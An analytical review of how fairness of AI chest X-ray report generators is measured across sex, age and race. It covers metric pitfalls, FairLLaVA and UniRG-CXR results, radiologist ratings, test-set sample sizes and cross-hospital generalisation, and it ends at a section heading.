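Fairness scores for report generators mostly measure how closely the generated reports match the reference reports for each patient group. A close match requires the model to detect disease, but it also depends on how long a group's reference reports are and how many conditions they mention. R2Gen, an older generator, scored higher for younger patients than for older ones on word overlap, but mostly lower on labels. Two training methods have since narrowed such gaps, but neither team had radiologists check whether the reports improved. The closest thing to such a check is a study from Seoul, in which radiologists rated reports from five generators and published the ratings by sex and age.

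### How to compute a gap

To compute a subgroup gap, researchers average a score over each group's reports and subtract the lowest average from the highest:

gap = highest group average − lowest group average

Chen and colleagues, who studied R2Gen, describe their main measure this way, but the formula in their methods section is different. It averages the absolute differences between "instance" i in one group and instance i in the other. If the instances are patients, the result would be well above zero even for two groups with identical scores, because individual reports vary. The formula makes more sense if the instances are training runs, which they may have meant, since they repeated each experiment at least five times.

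A model that writes bad reports for everyone can have a very small gap. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, therefore combine the gap with the overall score:

equity-scaled score = overall score ÷ (1 + gap)

They enter both numbers as percentages, so a gap of one point halves the score and a gap of two points cuts it to a third. This can favour a much worse model. On GREEN, a score for which a language model counts clinically significant errors, FairLLaVA gets 34.3 overall, while a comparison model that gives rarer groups more weight in training gets 24.4. But the gap between women and men is 1.80 points for FairLLaVA and 0.04 for the comparison model, so their equity-scaled scores are 12.3 and 23.4.

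The ranking can also depend on whether results are written as percentages or fractions. With percentages, FairLLaVA scores 6.34 on RadGraph-F1 by race, ahead of 4.14 for LLaVA-Rad, the strongest existing generator in the comparison. With fractions, the formula gives 0.276 for FairLLaVA and 0.281 for LLaVA-Rad, which reverses their order. The raw gap and the overall score are easier to interpret when reported side by side.

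### R2Gen by sex, age and race

Chen and colleagues trained R2Gen, a 2020 report generator, on 102,238 image–report pairs from MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 1,341. They compared its scores for women and men, patients under 65 and older patients, and Black and white patients. They measured word overlap with three versions of ROUGE, and scored the CheXpert labels by positive predictive value, sensitivity and F1. They ran the same comparisons on BART, a language model that summarises a report's text and never receives the image.

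| Comparison | Higher word overlap | Higher label scores, in most comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | Women |
| Age | Under 65 | 65 and over |
| Race | Black patients | White patients |

The word-overlap pattern was the same for both models. The label pattern held in 15 of 18 comparisons (three measures, three patient characteristics and two models). With R2Gen, women have an advantage on both kinds of score, but the model appears to favour younger patients on one kind and older patients on the other, and the direction also reverses for race.

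BART receives no images, so its gaps between groups must come from the text. If text alone can produce this pattern, R2Gen's similar gaps are weak evidence that it recognises disease less well in some groups.

Chen and colleagues looked for causes and found that ROUGE scores tended to be lower when the reference report was longer (correlation −0.21), and label scores tended to be higher when there were more positive labels (correlation 0.26). Older patients had slightly longer references (62.9 words versus 60.2) and slightly more labels (5.13 versus 5.01), which fits the direction of both age gaps. But these correlations account for only about 4% and 7% of the variation in scores, and the two age groups barely differ in length or labels, so other causes probably matter too.

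They also suggest that groups with more training cases score higher. The race results don't fit this well, since the training data has 64,783 pairs from white patients and only 19,568 from Black patients, yet Black patients' reports had higher word overlap. Chen and colleagues tested the idea by oversampling men to match the number of training cases from women, but the sex gap remained. The data had 50,273 pairs from men and 51,965 from women, so oversampling increased the number of pairs from men by only about 3%. The small shortage of men is therefore unlikely to have caused the sex gap, but the experiment wasn't a test of whether oversampling would help a much smaller group.

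The gaps were often wider when patients were grouped by two traits at once. For example, the difference in label scores between Black men and white women was larger than the difference by race or by sex alone. Of 18 such comparisons, 16 were significant, but Chen and colleagues had picked the pairs of groups with the largest gaps, which makes significant results more likely.

### Why equal skill can give unequal scores

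Suppose a generator writes a correct 30-word report for a patient in each of two groups, and every word also appears in the reference report. The reference has 40 words in the first group and 60 in the second. For word overlap,

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in generated report + words in reference)

This gives 60 ÷ 70, or 0.86, for the first patient and 60 ÷ 90, or 0.67, for the second. The 20 extra words in the second reference could be stock phrases, or a comparison with an earlier scan that the model never received. Chen and colleagues' formula for single words divides by the length of the reference alone, which makes the difference larger (0.75 and 0.50).

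Differences in length can be much larger in practice. In the Seoul study, *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, radiologists' reports had a median length of 5 words and MedGemma's had a median of 275. Even if a 275-word report contained all five words of the reference, its F1 would be only 0.04. Yet radiologists rated 71% of MedGemma's reports acceptable, compared with 74% of their colleagues' reports.

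Label F1 rises with prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, F1 is 0.59 if 10% of a group have the disease and 0.79 if 30% do. This may partly explain why older patients, who have more positive labels, tend to get higher label scores.

Researchers can avoid the effect of prevalence by comparing sensitivity and specificity instead. But these depend on how readily a model mentions disease. Among the classifiers that Lotfinia and colleagues tested, false-positive rates differed significantly between women and men in four of five datasets, while AUROC differed significantly in only one. A generator that mentions disease more readily in older patients would have higher sensitivity and lower specificity for them, even if it could tell sick patients from healthy ones equally well at every age.

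The labeller's errors can also affect a score twice, through the generated report and through the reference. Suppose a generator is always right but never uses the radiologist's wording. The labeller detects 90% of the reports that describe a disease and wrongly marks 2% of the others as positive, and it makes these errors independently on the two texts. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the labeller marks 108 references and 108 generated reports as positive, but only about 81 studies are positive in both. The generator's F1 is therefore 0.75 at this 10% prevalence, and it would be 0.86 at 30%. If the generator copied the radiologist's wording, the labeller would make the same mistakes on both texts and F1 would be 1.0.

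Labellers make more errors on older patients' reports, so correct reports for these patients may lose more points than this example suggests. RadCliQ, which Liu and colleagues used to test UniRG-CXR for fairness, combines label and wording measures, so it can have both problems.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording. *SDUCX* (Xu, Jin and Li, 2026) used 2,000 questions about 400 MIMIC-CXR studies to test a system in which a language model calls X-ray tools. Accuracy differed between patients under 60 and older patients by 2.2 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the language model. But choosing one of six answers is easier than writing a report, which also requires deciding what to mention.

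### How FairLLaVA works

A report generator's internal representations can reveal a patient's age, sex and race, as a classifier's can. Bhosale and colleagues suspect that generators use this information as a shortcut instead of relying on signs of disease, and they designed FairLLaVA to remove it. FairLLaVA connects an image encoder to Vicuna-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

First, a small classifier learns to predict the patient's group from *h*, a list of numbers taken from the middle layer of the language model. The classifier then stays fixed while the generator learns. The generator learns to predict the words of the radiologist's report and, at the same time, to reduce a penalty:

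penalty = average log p(group of patient i | h of patient i) − average log p(group of patient i | h of another patient)

The penalty is positive if *h* contains information about the patient's group, because the classifier then gives the true group a higher probability, on average, with that patient's own *h* than with another patient's. If *h* contains no such information, the two averages are equal and the penalty is zero. The generator does not need the patient's group as an input after training.

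The table compares FairLLaVA with LLaVA-Rad on MIMIC-CXR. Each gap is the best group's score minus the worst group's, in percentage points, across two sexes, three age groups or five racial groups. The figures come from the supplement by Bhosale and colleagues.

| | LLaVA-Rad | FairLLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4, overall | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| BLEU-4, gap by race / age / sex | 6.2 / 3.4 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 1.0 / 0.5 |
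| RadGraph-F1, overall | 29.8 | 28.5 |
| RadGraph-F1, gap by race / age / sex | 6.2 / 20.0 / 2.2 | 3.5 / 5.6 / 0.5 |
| GREEN, overall | 35.8 | 34.3 |
| GREEN, gap by race / age / sex | 8.0 / 16.9 / 2.3 | 10.0 / 12.3 / 1.8 |

FairLLaVA has the smaller gap in seven of these nine comparisons, but its overall scores are 1.3 to 1.5 points lower. Its race gap on GREEN is wider. Bhosale and colleagues emphasise that FairLLaVA has the best equity-scaled score in 7 of 12 comparisons with other models and methods. All seven use BLEU or RadGraph-F1, not GREEN.

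On PadChest, the Spanish collection, the changes were small. The age gap on GREEN fell from 31.5 points to 30.5. The equity-scaled RadGraph-F1 for sex rose from 12.9 to 15.1, mostly because an already small gap between the sexes shrank from 0.19 points to 0.04.

Some of the gaps may arise because the groups differ in other ways. Bhosale and colleagues therefore also compared racial groups only among patients of the same sex and age group, and did the same for age and sex. Here FairLLaVA had the smaller race gap on GREEN too (4.8 points versus 6.3 for LLaVA-Rad), so its wider gap in the table may partly reflect the mix of ages and sexes within each racial group.

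### Lower scores for the largest group

Bhosale and colleagues also report that several models do worse for white patients, the largest group in MIMIC-CXR. None of the existing models had its highest BLEU-4 or GREEN score for white patients. The highest score was almost always for Black patients, who had less than half as many training images as white patients.

This is further evidence that a larger share of the training data does not guarantee a higher score, but weaker evidence that the models are less accurate for white patients. In one analysis of 2,000 test reports, 1,381 came from white patients, so their average score can't be far from the overall average. The averages of small groups vary more by chance, and with four other groups, one of them will often have the highest average.

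Age may also contribute, because Black patients in MIMIC-CXR tend to be younger than white patients, and younger patients tend to have shorter reports, which are easier to match.

### Better reports or closer imitation?

Chen and colleagues also developed a training method to narrow the gaps. In each batch, the model learns only from the cases it finds hardest. To find them, they add two numbers for each case. One is the usual next-word error. The other is based on several candidate reports for the same image, which they rank by ROUGE and label score:

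ranking error = Σ max(0, margin − score of candidate + score of next-best candidate)

Here "score" is how highly the model rates a candidate, so the error is positive when the model doesn't prefer the better candidate by a large enough margin. Neither number uses the patient's sex, age or race. The method helps a group only if it has more of the hard cases.

On average, this training reduced the gaps in report generation and summarisation by 35%, and it typically changed overall scores by less than 2%. Most differences between patients who belong to two groups were no longer significant.

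But ROUGE and the label score were used both to rank the candidates in training and to measure the result. A model can improve its scores on them by learning to write more like the radiologists. Training on hard cases may even encourage this, because next-word error can be high when the disease is difficult to see, but also when the radiologist compared the image with an earlier one or wrote in an unusual style. Cases that are hard for those last two reasons teach the model more about writing than about X-rays.

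FairLLaVA's penalty uses none of the evaluation scores, which makes its gains somewhat more convincing. But every score compares the generated report with the reference, and the gains are largest on the scores that depend most on wording. The race gap fell by 90% on BLEU-4 and 44% on RadGraph-F1 but rose by 24% on GREEN, which should depend least on exact wording. The age gap fell by 72% on RadGraph-F1 but only 27% on GREEN. Closer imitation of the references probably explains part of this pattern.

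A narrower gap could also mean that the model got worse for the group that had done best. The overall scores can't rule this out. Only 87 of those 2,000 test reports came from patients under 45, so even a 14-point drop in their average would lower the overall score by 0.6 points.

Bhosale and colleagues paired each patient with a similar one from another group, requiring the same CheXpert labels and similar image features, and measured the difference in score within each pair. On RadGraph-F1, the average difference within pairs from different racial groups was 13.7 points for LLaVA-Rad and 6.7 for FairLLaVA. On GREEN, the two models had similar differences (24.5 and 23.1). These numbers are hard to interpret without pairs from the same group for comparison, since two similar white patients could also have very different scores.

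The FairLLaVA paper also checks whether the model still reports the diseases that are common in each group. According to the paper's labels, 74% of the reference reports for patients under 45 were positive for pneumothorax, and so were 74% of the generated ones. Only about 4% of all MIMIC-CXR reports have a positive label for pneumothorax. The check probably counted every mention, including "no pneumothorax". If so, it shows only that the model writes about the same conditions as the radiologists.

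The same problem could affect the direct comparison between FairLLaVA, whose equity-scaled label scores are about 69, and Chen and colleagues' older method, whose scores are about 24. Even if the labels are right, most of that difference may come from FairLLaVA's newer and much larger language model.

### Radiologists' ratings by group

Radiologists who look at the X-ray can accept a correct report that is worded differently from the reference report, and can credit a finding that the reference omits. If they rate reports on different groups of patients, they can also tell whether one group's lower score comes from missed disease, false alarms or a difference in style.

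In the Seoul study, three thoracic radiologists rated reports on 478 emergency patients without knowing whether a model or a colleague had written them. The supplement splits the ratings by sex and age, but not by race. The table gives the share of ratings in which a radiologist judged the report acceptable as it was or after minor changes.

| Report written by | Men | Women | Under 65 | 65 and over |
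|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 76.4% | 71.3% | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| AIRead | 85.2% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| MedGemma | 71.7% | 70.9% | 75.4% | 68.2% |
| MAIRA-2 | 67.5% | 62.9% | 74.3% | 58.6% |
| MedVersa | 67.1% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 58.6% |
| Lingshu | 42.3% | 39.3% | 49.8% | 34.0% |

MedVersa's reports were acceptable 8.3 points less often for women than for men. But the radiologists' own reports also did 5.1 points worse for women, so the women's X-rays may have been harder to interpret. Subtracting the radiologists' gap from MedVersa's leaves 3.2 points. The same subtraction reduces MAIRA-2's age gap from 15.7 points to 5.5. However, it also hides any bias that the model shares with radiologists.

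AIRead was the only source whose reports did slightly better for older patients. It comes from Soombit.ai, a company where two of the study's authors work.

The raters also recorded statements that could not have been derived from a single frontal image, such as comparisons with an earlier scan. They found such statements in 17.1% of ratings of Lingshu's reports on women and 6.9% of ratings of its reports on men. For MAIRA-2, the rate was lower for women (14.7%) than for men (19.3%).

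Lim and colleagues did not test any of these differences between groups. Their p-values compare each model with the radiologists within one group, such as women. By similar trends across subgroups, they mean that the models compare with radiologists in much the same way in each group. With only 196 women, the 8.3-point gap for MedVersa could be due to chance. The study also had same-day CT scans, which could be used to compare missed disease between groups without relying on anyone's reading of the X-ray, but its results for individual findings combine all patients.

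*CPVB-RG* (2026) describes another reader study, a review of 135 generated reports that its developers sampled by finding so that rare conditions would be included. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a generator with 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals and analysed complex cases separately. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* includes a larger study with 8,580 ratings of generated chest X-ray reports, although many are repeated ratings of the same cases.

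Comparing patient groups would require the same readers for every group, because radiologists differ in how strict they are. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists put generated reports into the same risk category only 55% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.45. If one had rated the women's reports and the other the men's, their disagreement could have been mistaken for a difference between the sexes. Even with the same readers, it's hard to hide the patient's group completely, since a chest X-ray often shows the patient's sex and approximate age.

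## Are the test sets large enough to show that a generator is fair?

The public test sets are too small. If a generator detected 80% of pleural effusions in men and 60% in women, a test on the 200 CheXpert Plus studies would fail to find a significant difference more than half the time. MIMIC-CXR has 2,347 test studies with findings, but they come from only 289 patients. Either set can reveal a very large gap in a common condition, but is too small to show that a generator works about equally well for two groups, which a claim of fairness requires.

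### The claim about UniRG-CXR

Liu and colleagues conclude that UniRG-CXR shows "equitable performance across demographics". Microsoft's blog post announcing the model, *UniRG*, also calls its performance stable across age, gender and race. The evidence is 12 comparisons on the CheXpert Plus test set, scored as 1/RadCliQ, where higher is better.

| Comparison | Among | Scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
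| Women / men | Everyone | 1.01 / 1.02 | −0.01 |
| Women / men | Under 60 | 0.96 / 1.04 | −0.09 |
| Women / men | 60 and over | 1.06 / 1.02 | 0.04 |
| Women / men | White patients | 1.13 / 1.03 | 0.11 |
| Women / men | Non-white patients | 0.92 / 1.04 | −0.12 |
| Under 60 / 60 and over | Everyone | 0.99 / 1.03 | −0.04 |
| Under 60 / 60 and over | Women | 0.96 / 1.06 | −0.10 |
| Under 60 / 60 and over | White patients | 1.11 / 1.04 | 0.08 |
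| White / non-white | Everyone | 1.06 / 0.96 | 0.10 |
| White / non-white | Women | 1.13 / 0.92 | 0.22 |
| White / non-white | Men | 1.03 / 1.04 | −0.01 |
| White / non-white | 60 and over | 1.04 / 1.03 | 0.01 |

(Some differences don't match the scores exactly because of rounding.)

Liu and colleagues tested each difference with a bootstrap. They resampled the test studies 1,200 times with replacement, calculated the difference each time, and divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. No result was beyond ±1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The test is a reasonable way to look for a difference, but the paper reports only "p ≥ 0.05" for each comparison, without group sizes or confidence intervals.

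Women and men have almost the same overall score only because two larger differences cancel out. Women score 0.11 higher than men among white patients but 0.12 lower among non-white patients.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

The test result gives a minimum width for one of the missing intervals. The 0.22 gap between white and non-white women was not significant, so its standard deviation must be at least 0.22 ÷ 1.96, or 0.11. The 95% interval therefore runs from zero or below to 0.44 or above. A gap of 0.44 would be as large as the difference between UniRG-CXR and GPT-5 on first examinations in MIMIC-CXR.

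The true gap may well be much smaller than 0.22, because that is the largest of 12 differences and chance tends to inflate the largest. The data are compatible with either no gap or a very large one.

Liu and colleagues treat a difference of similar size between two models as a clear improvement. On a private collection of 11,815 studies, UniRG-CXR beat MedGemma by 0.19 (p < 0.0001). That test had far more studies, and both models wrote reports on the same ones, so hard cases affected both scores. A comparison between women and men uses different patients for each group, so a few hard cases in one group can shift the difference.

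*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that a model passes an ordinary significance test unless the data show that it is unfair, so a small dataset makes passing easier. An equivalence test instead assumes that the gap between groups is at least as large as some margin, and the model passes only if the data show that the gap is smaller. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) states that, at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie between −margin and +margin, and that researchers must choose the margin before the experiment.

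UniRG-CXR would fail such a test for white and non-white women at any margin below about 0.40. The overall gap between women and men is only 0.01, but this is weak evidence of equality. If scores vary as much in men as in women, the 90% interval around this gap probably extends at least 0.13 in each direction, so the data cannot rule out a gap of 0.14.

Choosing the margin is a medical decision, and it is difficult with RadCliQ because it is hard to say how much harm a difference of 0.1 does. A margin for sensitivity is easier to defend. For example, a hospital might decide that a generator may miss at most 5 percentage points more effusions in women than in men. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, suggest that auditors could base the margin on the unfairness in current care.

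### How many cases are enough?

For sensitivity, only patients who have the condition count. Suppose a generator detects 80% of effusions in both women and men, and the test set has 30 cases of each. The 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30) = 0.20

or 20 percentage points either way. Adding cases to only one group helps little. With 30 women and an unlimited number of men, the margin is still 14 points.

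Power is the probability that a test finds a gap that really exists. Using the approach of Singh and colleagues, the number of positive cases needed in each group for 80% power is approximately

7.85 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ gap²

where 7.85 combines the 5% significance level with the 80% power. A 20-point gap takes about 63 cases per group, a 10-point gap about 250, and a 5-point gap about 1,000. Showing that a 5-point gap exceeds a tolerated gap of 2 points takes about 2,800, because the formula then uses the remaining 3 points. An equivalence test with a 5-point margin takes about 1,100 per group, even if the true gap is zero.

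The real test sets fall far short of these numbers. *LaB-RAG* (2024), a paper on a report generator, reports the number of positive CheXbert labels in both test sets. It does not split these counts by sex, so the table divides them between women and men in proportion to each sex's share of the studies. The calculation again assumes that the generator detects 80% of cases and, for now, that all studies are independent.

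| Condition | MIMIC-CXR, positive studies | Women / men | Margin of error | CheXpert Plus, positive studies | Women / men | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 909 | 399 / 462 | 5 points | 63 | 30 / 33 | 20 points |
| Pneumonia | 310 | 136 / 158 | 9 points | 21 | 10 / 11 | 34 points |
| Fracture | 127 | 56 / 65 | 14 points | 11 | 5 / 6 | 47 points |
| Pneumothorax | 78 | 34 / 40 | 18 points | 20 | 9 / 10 | 36 points |

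(The sexes don't add up to the MIMIC-CXR totals because 123 of the 2,347 studies have no recorded sex. The MIMIC-CXR labels come from findings and the CheXpert Plus labels from impressions. The largest margins are only rough, as the formula works poorly with so few cases.)

Neither test set has 1,000 positive studies from each sex for any condition. In MIMIC-CXR, 5.4% of test reports mention a fracture as present, so getting 1,000 positive studies from each sex would take about 18,500 studies of women and 18,500 of men.

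Comparisons by race are weaker still. The MIMIC-CXR test set has 478 studies of Black patients. Probably about eight of these include pneumothorax, because a study of classifiers by Zhang and colleagues found the label on 1.8% of Black patients' images, compared with 4.0% of white patients'. If the condition were equally common in every group, there would be 16. CheXpert Plus has eight Black patients in total. They make up about a tenth of the non-white group, so a drop of 0.5 in their average score would lower that group's score by only about 0.05.

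### Many studies, few patients

The margins of error for MIMIC-CXR are too narrow, because its 2,347 test studies come from only 289 patients, about eight studies each. If a generator misses an unusual-looking effusion, it may well miss it again in the same patient the next day, so the second study adds less information than a study of a new patient would.

A standard correction uses the average number of studies per patient, *m*, and the correlation between results from the same patient, *r*:

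effective number = number of studies ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With eight studies per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.1, so the 2,347 studies carry about as much information as 757 independent ones. The 0.3 is an assumption; a correlation of 0.1 gives 1,381 and 0.5 gives 522. The formula also assumes that every patient has the same number of studies, and the effective number is lower if a few patients have dozens.

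The margin for a single condition depends on how many positive studies each patient has. The 909 studies with effusion come from at most 289 patients, so each affected patient has at least three on average. With the same correlation of 0.3, the margin for effusion rises from 5 points to at least 7.

Lotfinia and colleagues measured the effect of repeated images on classifier results, using test patients who mostly had three or four images. When they resampled whole patients, the difference expected by chance was typically 1.44 times as large for sensitivity as when they counted images, and 2.10 times as large for false-positive rates. That is like losing about half of the images for sensitivity and three-quarters for false-positive rates. Report generators may behave differently, but their test studies also come from repeated patients, so a bootstrap on MIMIC-CXR should resample patients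 rather than studies. CheXpert Plus avoids this problem because its 200 test studies come from 200 patients.

The MIMIC-CXR test set also has few healthy or young patients. Johnson and colleagues started with the 687 hand-labelled reports, which were chosen to cover every condition, and added every other study of the same patients. In the full test split, 98% of patients have at least one study with a finding, compared with 68% in the training set. This gives researchers more cases of disease, but only 144 of the 2,347 studies have the No Finding label. A comparison of false alarms in normal studies would therefore rest on roughly 60 studies of women and 70 of men. Three-quarters of the studies with a known age are of patients aged 61 or over, which leaves few for testing a generator on younger patients.

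### Older Black women, and other combined groups

Dividing patients by more characteristics makes each group smaller. About four of the eight Black patients in the CheXpert Plus test set are probably women, and perhaps two of those are over 60. Two patients are too few to show how well a generator works for older Black women.

Testing on a larger share of MIMIC-CXR would help somewhat. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) splits the dataset differently and has a test set of 7,584, of which 924 are from Black women. If their ages match those of the other women in the set, about 430 of those are from women aged 60 or over. At the rates that Zhang and colleagues give for Black patients, these would include about eight with a pneumothorax label and three with a fracture label. A new split also requires retraining existing generators, because they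 were trained on data from many of the patients in the new test set.

Small groups also limit fairness tests on other kinds of data. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of clinical AI, had adequate statistical power for 75% of groups defined by one characteristic, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a gap in its data and detected it in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group without a significant gap as unresolved and publishing its size, its confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected.

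Some groups are too small for any result to be significant, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out. Suppose a generator misses 20% of fractures overall. If a group has only one fracture and the generator misses it, the result isn't significant, because a miss had a 20% chance of happening anyway. If the group has two fractures and the generator misses both, the probability is 4%, which is just low enough to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

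Small groups can also produce large gaps by chance. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found that classifiers often scored much higher or much lower for Asian patients in MIMIC-CXR, and suggested that the small number of positive cases was the reason. In the official test set, 85 studies with findings come from Asian patients, or about ten people at the average of eight studies per patient.

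### The more comparisons, the more false findings

If a generator worked equally well for everyone, 12 independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant gap. The 12 UniRG-CXR comparisons overlap, so the chance of a false finding there is somewhat lower. A researcher who tested each of the 14 CheXpert categories by sex, age and race would run 42 tests and could expect about two false findings.

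The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.4% for 12 tests. This protects against false findings but makes real differences harder to detect. The number of positive cases needed to find a 5-point gap rises from about 1,000 per group to about 1,760.

Correcting for multiple comparisons would not change which UniRG-CXR results are significant, since none were significant without a correction, but it would make the absence of significant results less informative. An equivalence test needs no correction if a developer claims that all 12 gaps are small, because every comparison must pass. This keeps the risk of a false claim at 5%, but one small group is enough to make the whole claim fail.

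### What could ReXGradient settle?

ReXGradient's private test set is much better suited to this question, with 10,000 studies from 7,004 patients, or about 1.4 per patient. With a within-patient correlation of 0.3, it is equivalent to about 8,900 independent studies, nearly 12 times as many as MIMIC-CXR's test set.

If half of the patients in the test set are women, as in the public ReXGradient data, and 10% of studies show an effusion, each sex has about 500 cases. The margin of error for the difference in sensitivity is then about 5 points. An equivalence test with a 5-point margin could succeed only if the measured gap were below about 1 point. For a condition found in 1% of studies, the margin of error would be about 16 points. If the test set includes children, as the public data do, researchers could also use it to test generators on them.

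The private test set may be of little use for comparing racial groups, since Zhang and colleagues do not report how often hospitals filled in the ethnic-group field, even in the public data. The private studies also come from 67 sites, an average of about 150 each. If Black and white patients mostly attend different sites, a gap in the generator's performance between the two groups could reflect the sites' reporting styles. Comparing patients within each site would avoid this problem, but many sites would have only a few patients from the smaller group.

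Outside researchers cannot run these tests on the private set because its data are undisclosed. Liu and colleagues did no significance tests on their leaderboard results for this reason, and an analysis by patient group would also have to come from the organisers. The organisers' published margins also need checking. *ReXrank* gives MedVersa's score as 0.98 ± 0.05 on ReXGradient and 0.92 ± 0.02 on MIMIC-CXR, although ReXGradient has over four times as many studies. For both margins to be right, scores for individual reports would have to vary about five times as much on ReXGradient as on MIMIC-CXR.

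The public release has its own test split of 10,000 studies from 6,807 patients, none of whom are in the training split, and it includes each patient's age and sex. A developer who wants to claim that a generator works equally well for women and men could set a margin and run the equivalence test there without waiting for the organisers.

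## Do results from these datasets carry over to other hospitals?

Results from these datasets partly carry over to other hospitals. Image classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR usually lose some accuracy elsewhere, but much less than the near-chance results of Rafferty and Rajan suggest. The report generator UniRG-CXR beat its competitors on two American datasets that its developers had kept out of training. Evidence from other countries is much more limited. Disease frequency, labelling and writing style differ between hospitals along with the images, so a model can score lower at a new hospital without reading X-rays worse there.

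### What changes from one hospital to another

| What changes | How it can lower a score | Does the model read images worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Ages, body shapes or diseases that were rare in training | Often |
| Equipment and views | Different contrast or resolution, or more bedside images | Often |
| Disease frequency | Positive predictive value and F1 fall when a disease is rarer | No |
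| Labelling rules | A different wording or definition counts as disease | No |
| Writing style | Correct sentences share fewer words with the reference report | No |

A model may make more mistakes at a new hospital because the cases there are harder. If patients have fainter disease, or several diseases at once, a model trained on that hospital's own images would also make more mistakes. The fairest comparison is therefore with a local model. If an outside classifier scores 0.76 on the new hospital's images and a local one scores 0.80, training elsewhere lowered the score by about 0.04, whatever the outside classifier scored at its original hospital.

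Labels can differ greatly even for the same images. Several teams have relabelled parts of ChestX-ray14, and Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) compared the new labels with the originals in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*. For pneumonia, the F1 between the two sets was as low as 0.10. A classifier that had learned to predict the original pneumonia labels would do badly on the new ones.

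### Seven classifiers on four datasets

Rafferty and Rajan trained seven kinds of image classifier on each of four datasets and tested each one on all four, using only PA views and six labels. *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?* (Pooch, Ballester and Barros, 2019) reported a similar, earlier experiment with one kind of classifier, all frontal views and eight labels. Each cell below gives the median AUROC (0.5 is chance) of Rafferty and Rajan's seven classifiers, then the AUROC from the 2019 paper.

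| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.51 / 0.76 | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.82 |
| CheXpert | 0.63 / 0.79 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.55 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.82 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.64 / 0.74 | 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.91 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.79 |
| PadChest | 0.54 / 0.71 | 0.59 / 0.68 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.94 / 0.83 |

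In the two experiments, performance fell by very different amounts when classifiers trained in Boston were tested on images from Stanford. Rafferty and Rajan's classifiers scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on MIMIC-CXR and between 0.50 and 0.58 on CheXpert, so most of them were barely better than guessing on CheXpert. The classifier of Pooch and colleagues fell from 0.83 to 0.76. A classifier trained at Stanford scored 0.80 on the same test images, so the move accounts for about 0.04 of the drop, and the rest comes from CheXpert being a harder test.

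Other studies report results much closer to the older one. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* describes a classifier trained on 66,000 MIMIC-CXR images, with reported AUROCs of 0.772 on MIMIC-CXR, 0.700 on CheXpert, 0.721 on PadChest, 0.661 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.641 on VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection. *RadPRISM* (2026) describes a model trained at another institution that averaged 0.861 on Stanford images across the conditions its developers could match to CheXpert categories. It did best on pneumothorax (0.973) and worst on fracture (0.767).

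The restriction to PA views is unlikely to explain the poor result in the newer experiment. It removes one difference between the hospitals, which should make transfer between them easier, and the 0.700 on CheXpert also comes from PA images.

The fixed thresholds can't explain an AUROC of 0.5 either, because AUROC doesn't use a threshold, but they do explain part of the drop in other scores. Rafferty and Rajan chose the threshold for each condition that gave the best F1 at the training hospital, then used it everywhere. On CheXpert, the classifiers from Boston labelled far too many images positive. Their sensitivity was 0.88 to 0.94 but their specificity was only 0.25 to 0.39, and F1 fell from 0.65–0.87 at the training hospital to 0.30–0.37. A hospital that installed such a model without adjusting it could have the same problem.

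Undersampling is a more plausible contributor. Rafferty and Rajan used one-sided selection, which removes images from the common classes, mainly those that are redundant or closely resemble a rarer class. They seem to have done this before splitting the data, so the test sets would have lost hard cases too. That could explain why, for every dataset, their classifiers score higher than the older ones when trained and tested on the same dataset. The selection left only 14,180 CheXpert images, but classifiers trained on CheXpert still scored 0.74 to 0.85 on the remaining test images, so those images and their labels were good enough to distinguish a useful classifier from a useless one.

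Two details suggest a technical problem in the experiment. First, similar networks trained on the same Boston images gave very different results in Spain. ResNet101 scored 0.860 on PadChest, while the closely related ResNeXt101 scored 0.485. A real difference between the hospitals should affect both. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network once, with one random seed, so unstable training is possible. Second, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 for a classifier that guesses at random. For the seven classifiers trained on Boston images and tested on Stanford ones, they add up to between 1.19 and 1.30, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC close to 0.5.

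The near-chance figures therefore overstate the usual loss. A drop of 0.04 to 0.13 is more typical for a classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR, partly because the test sets are harder and the labels differ.

### Is it the images or the labels?

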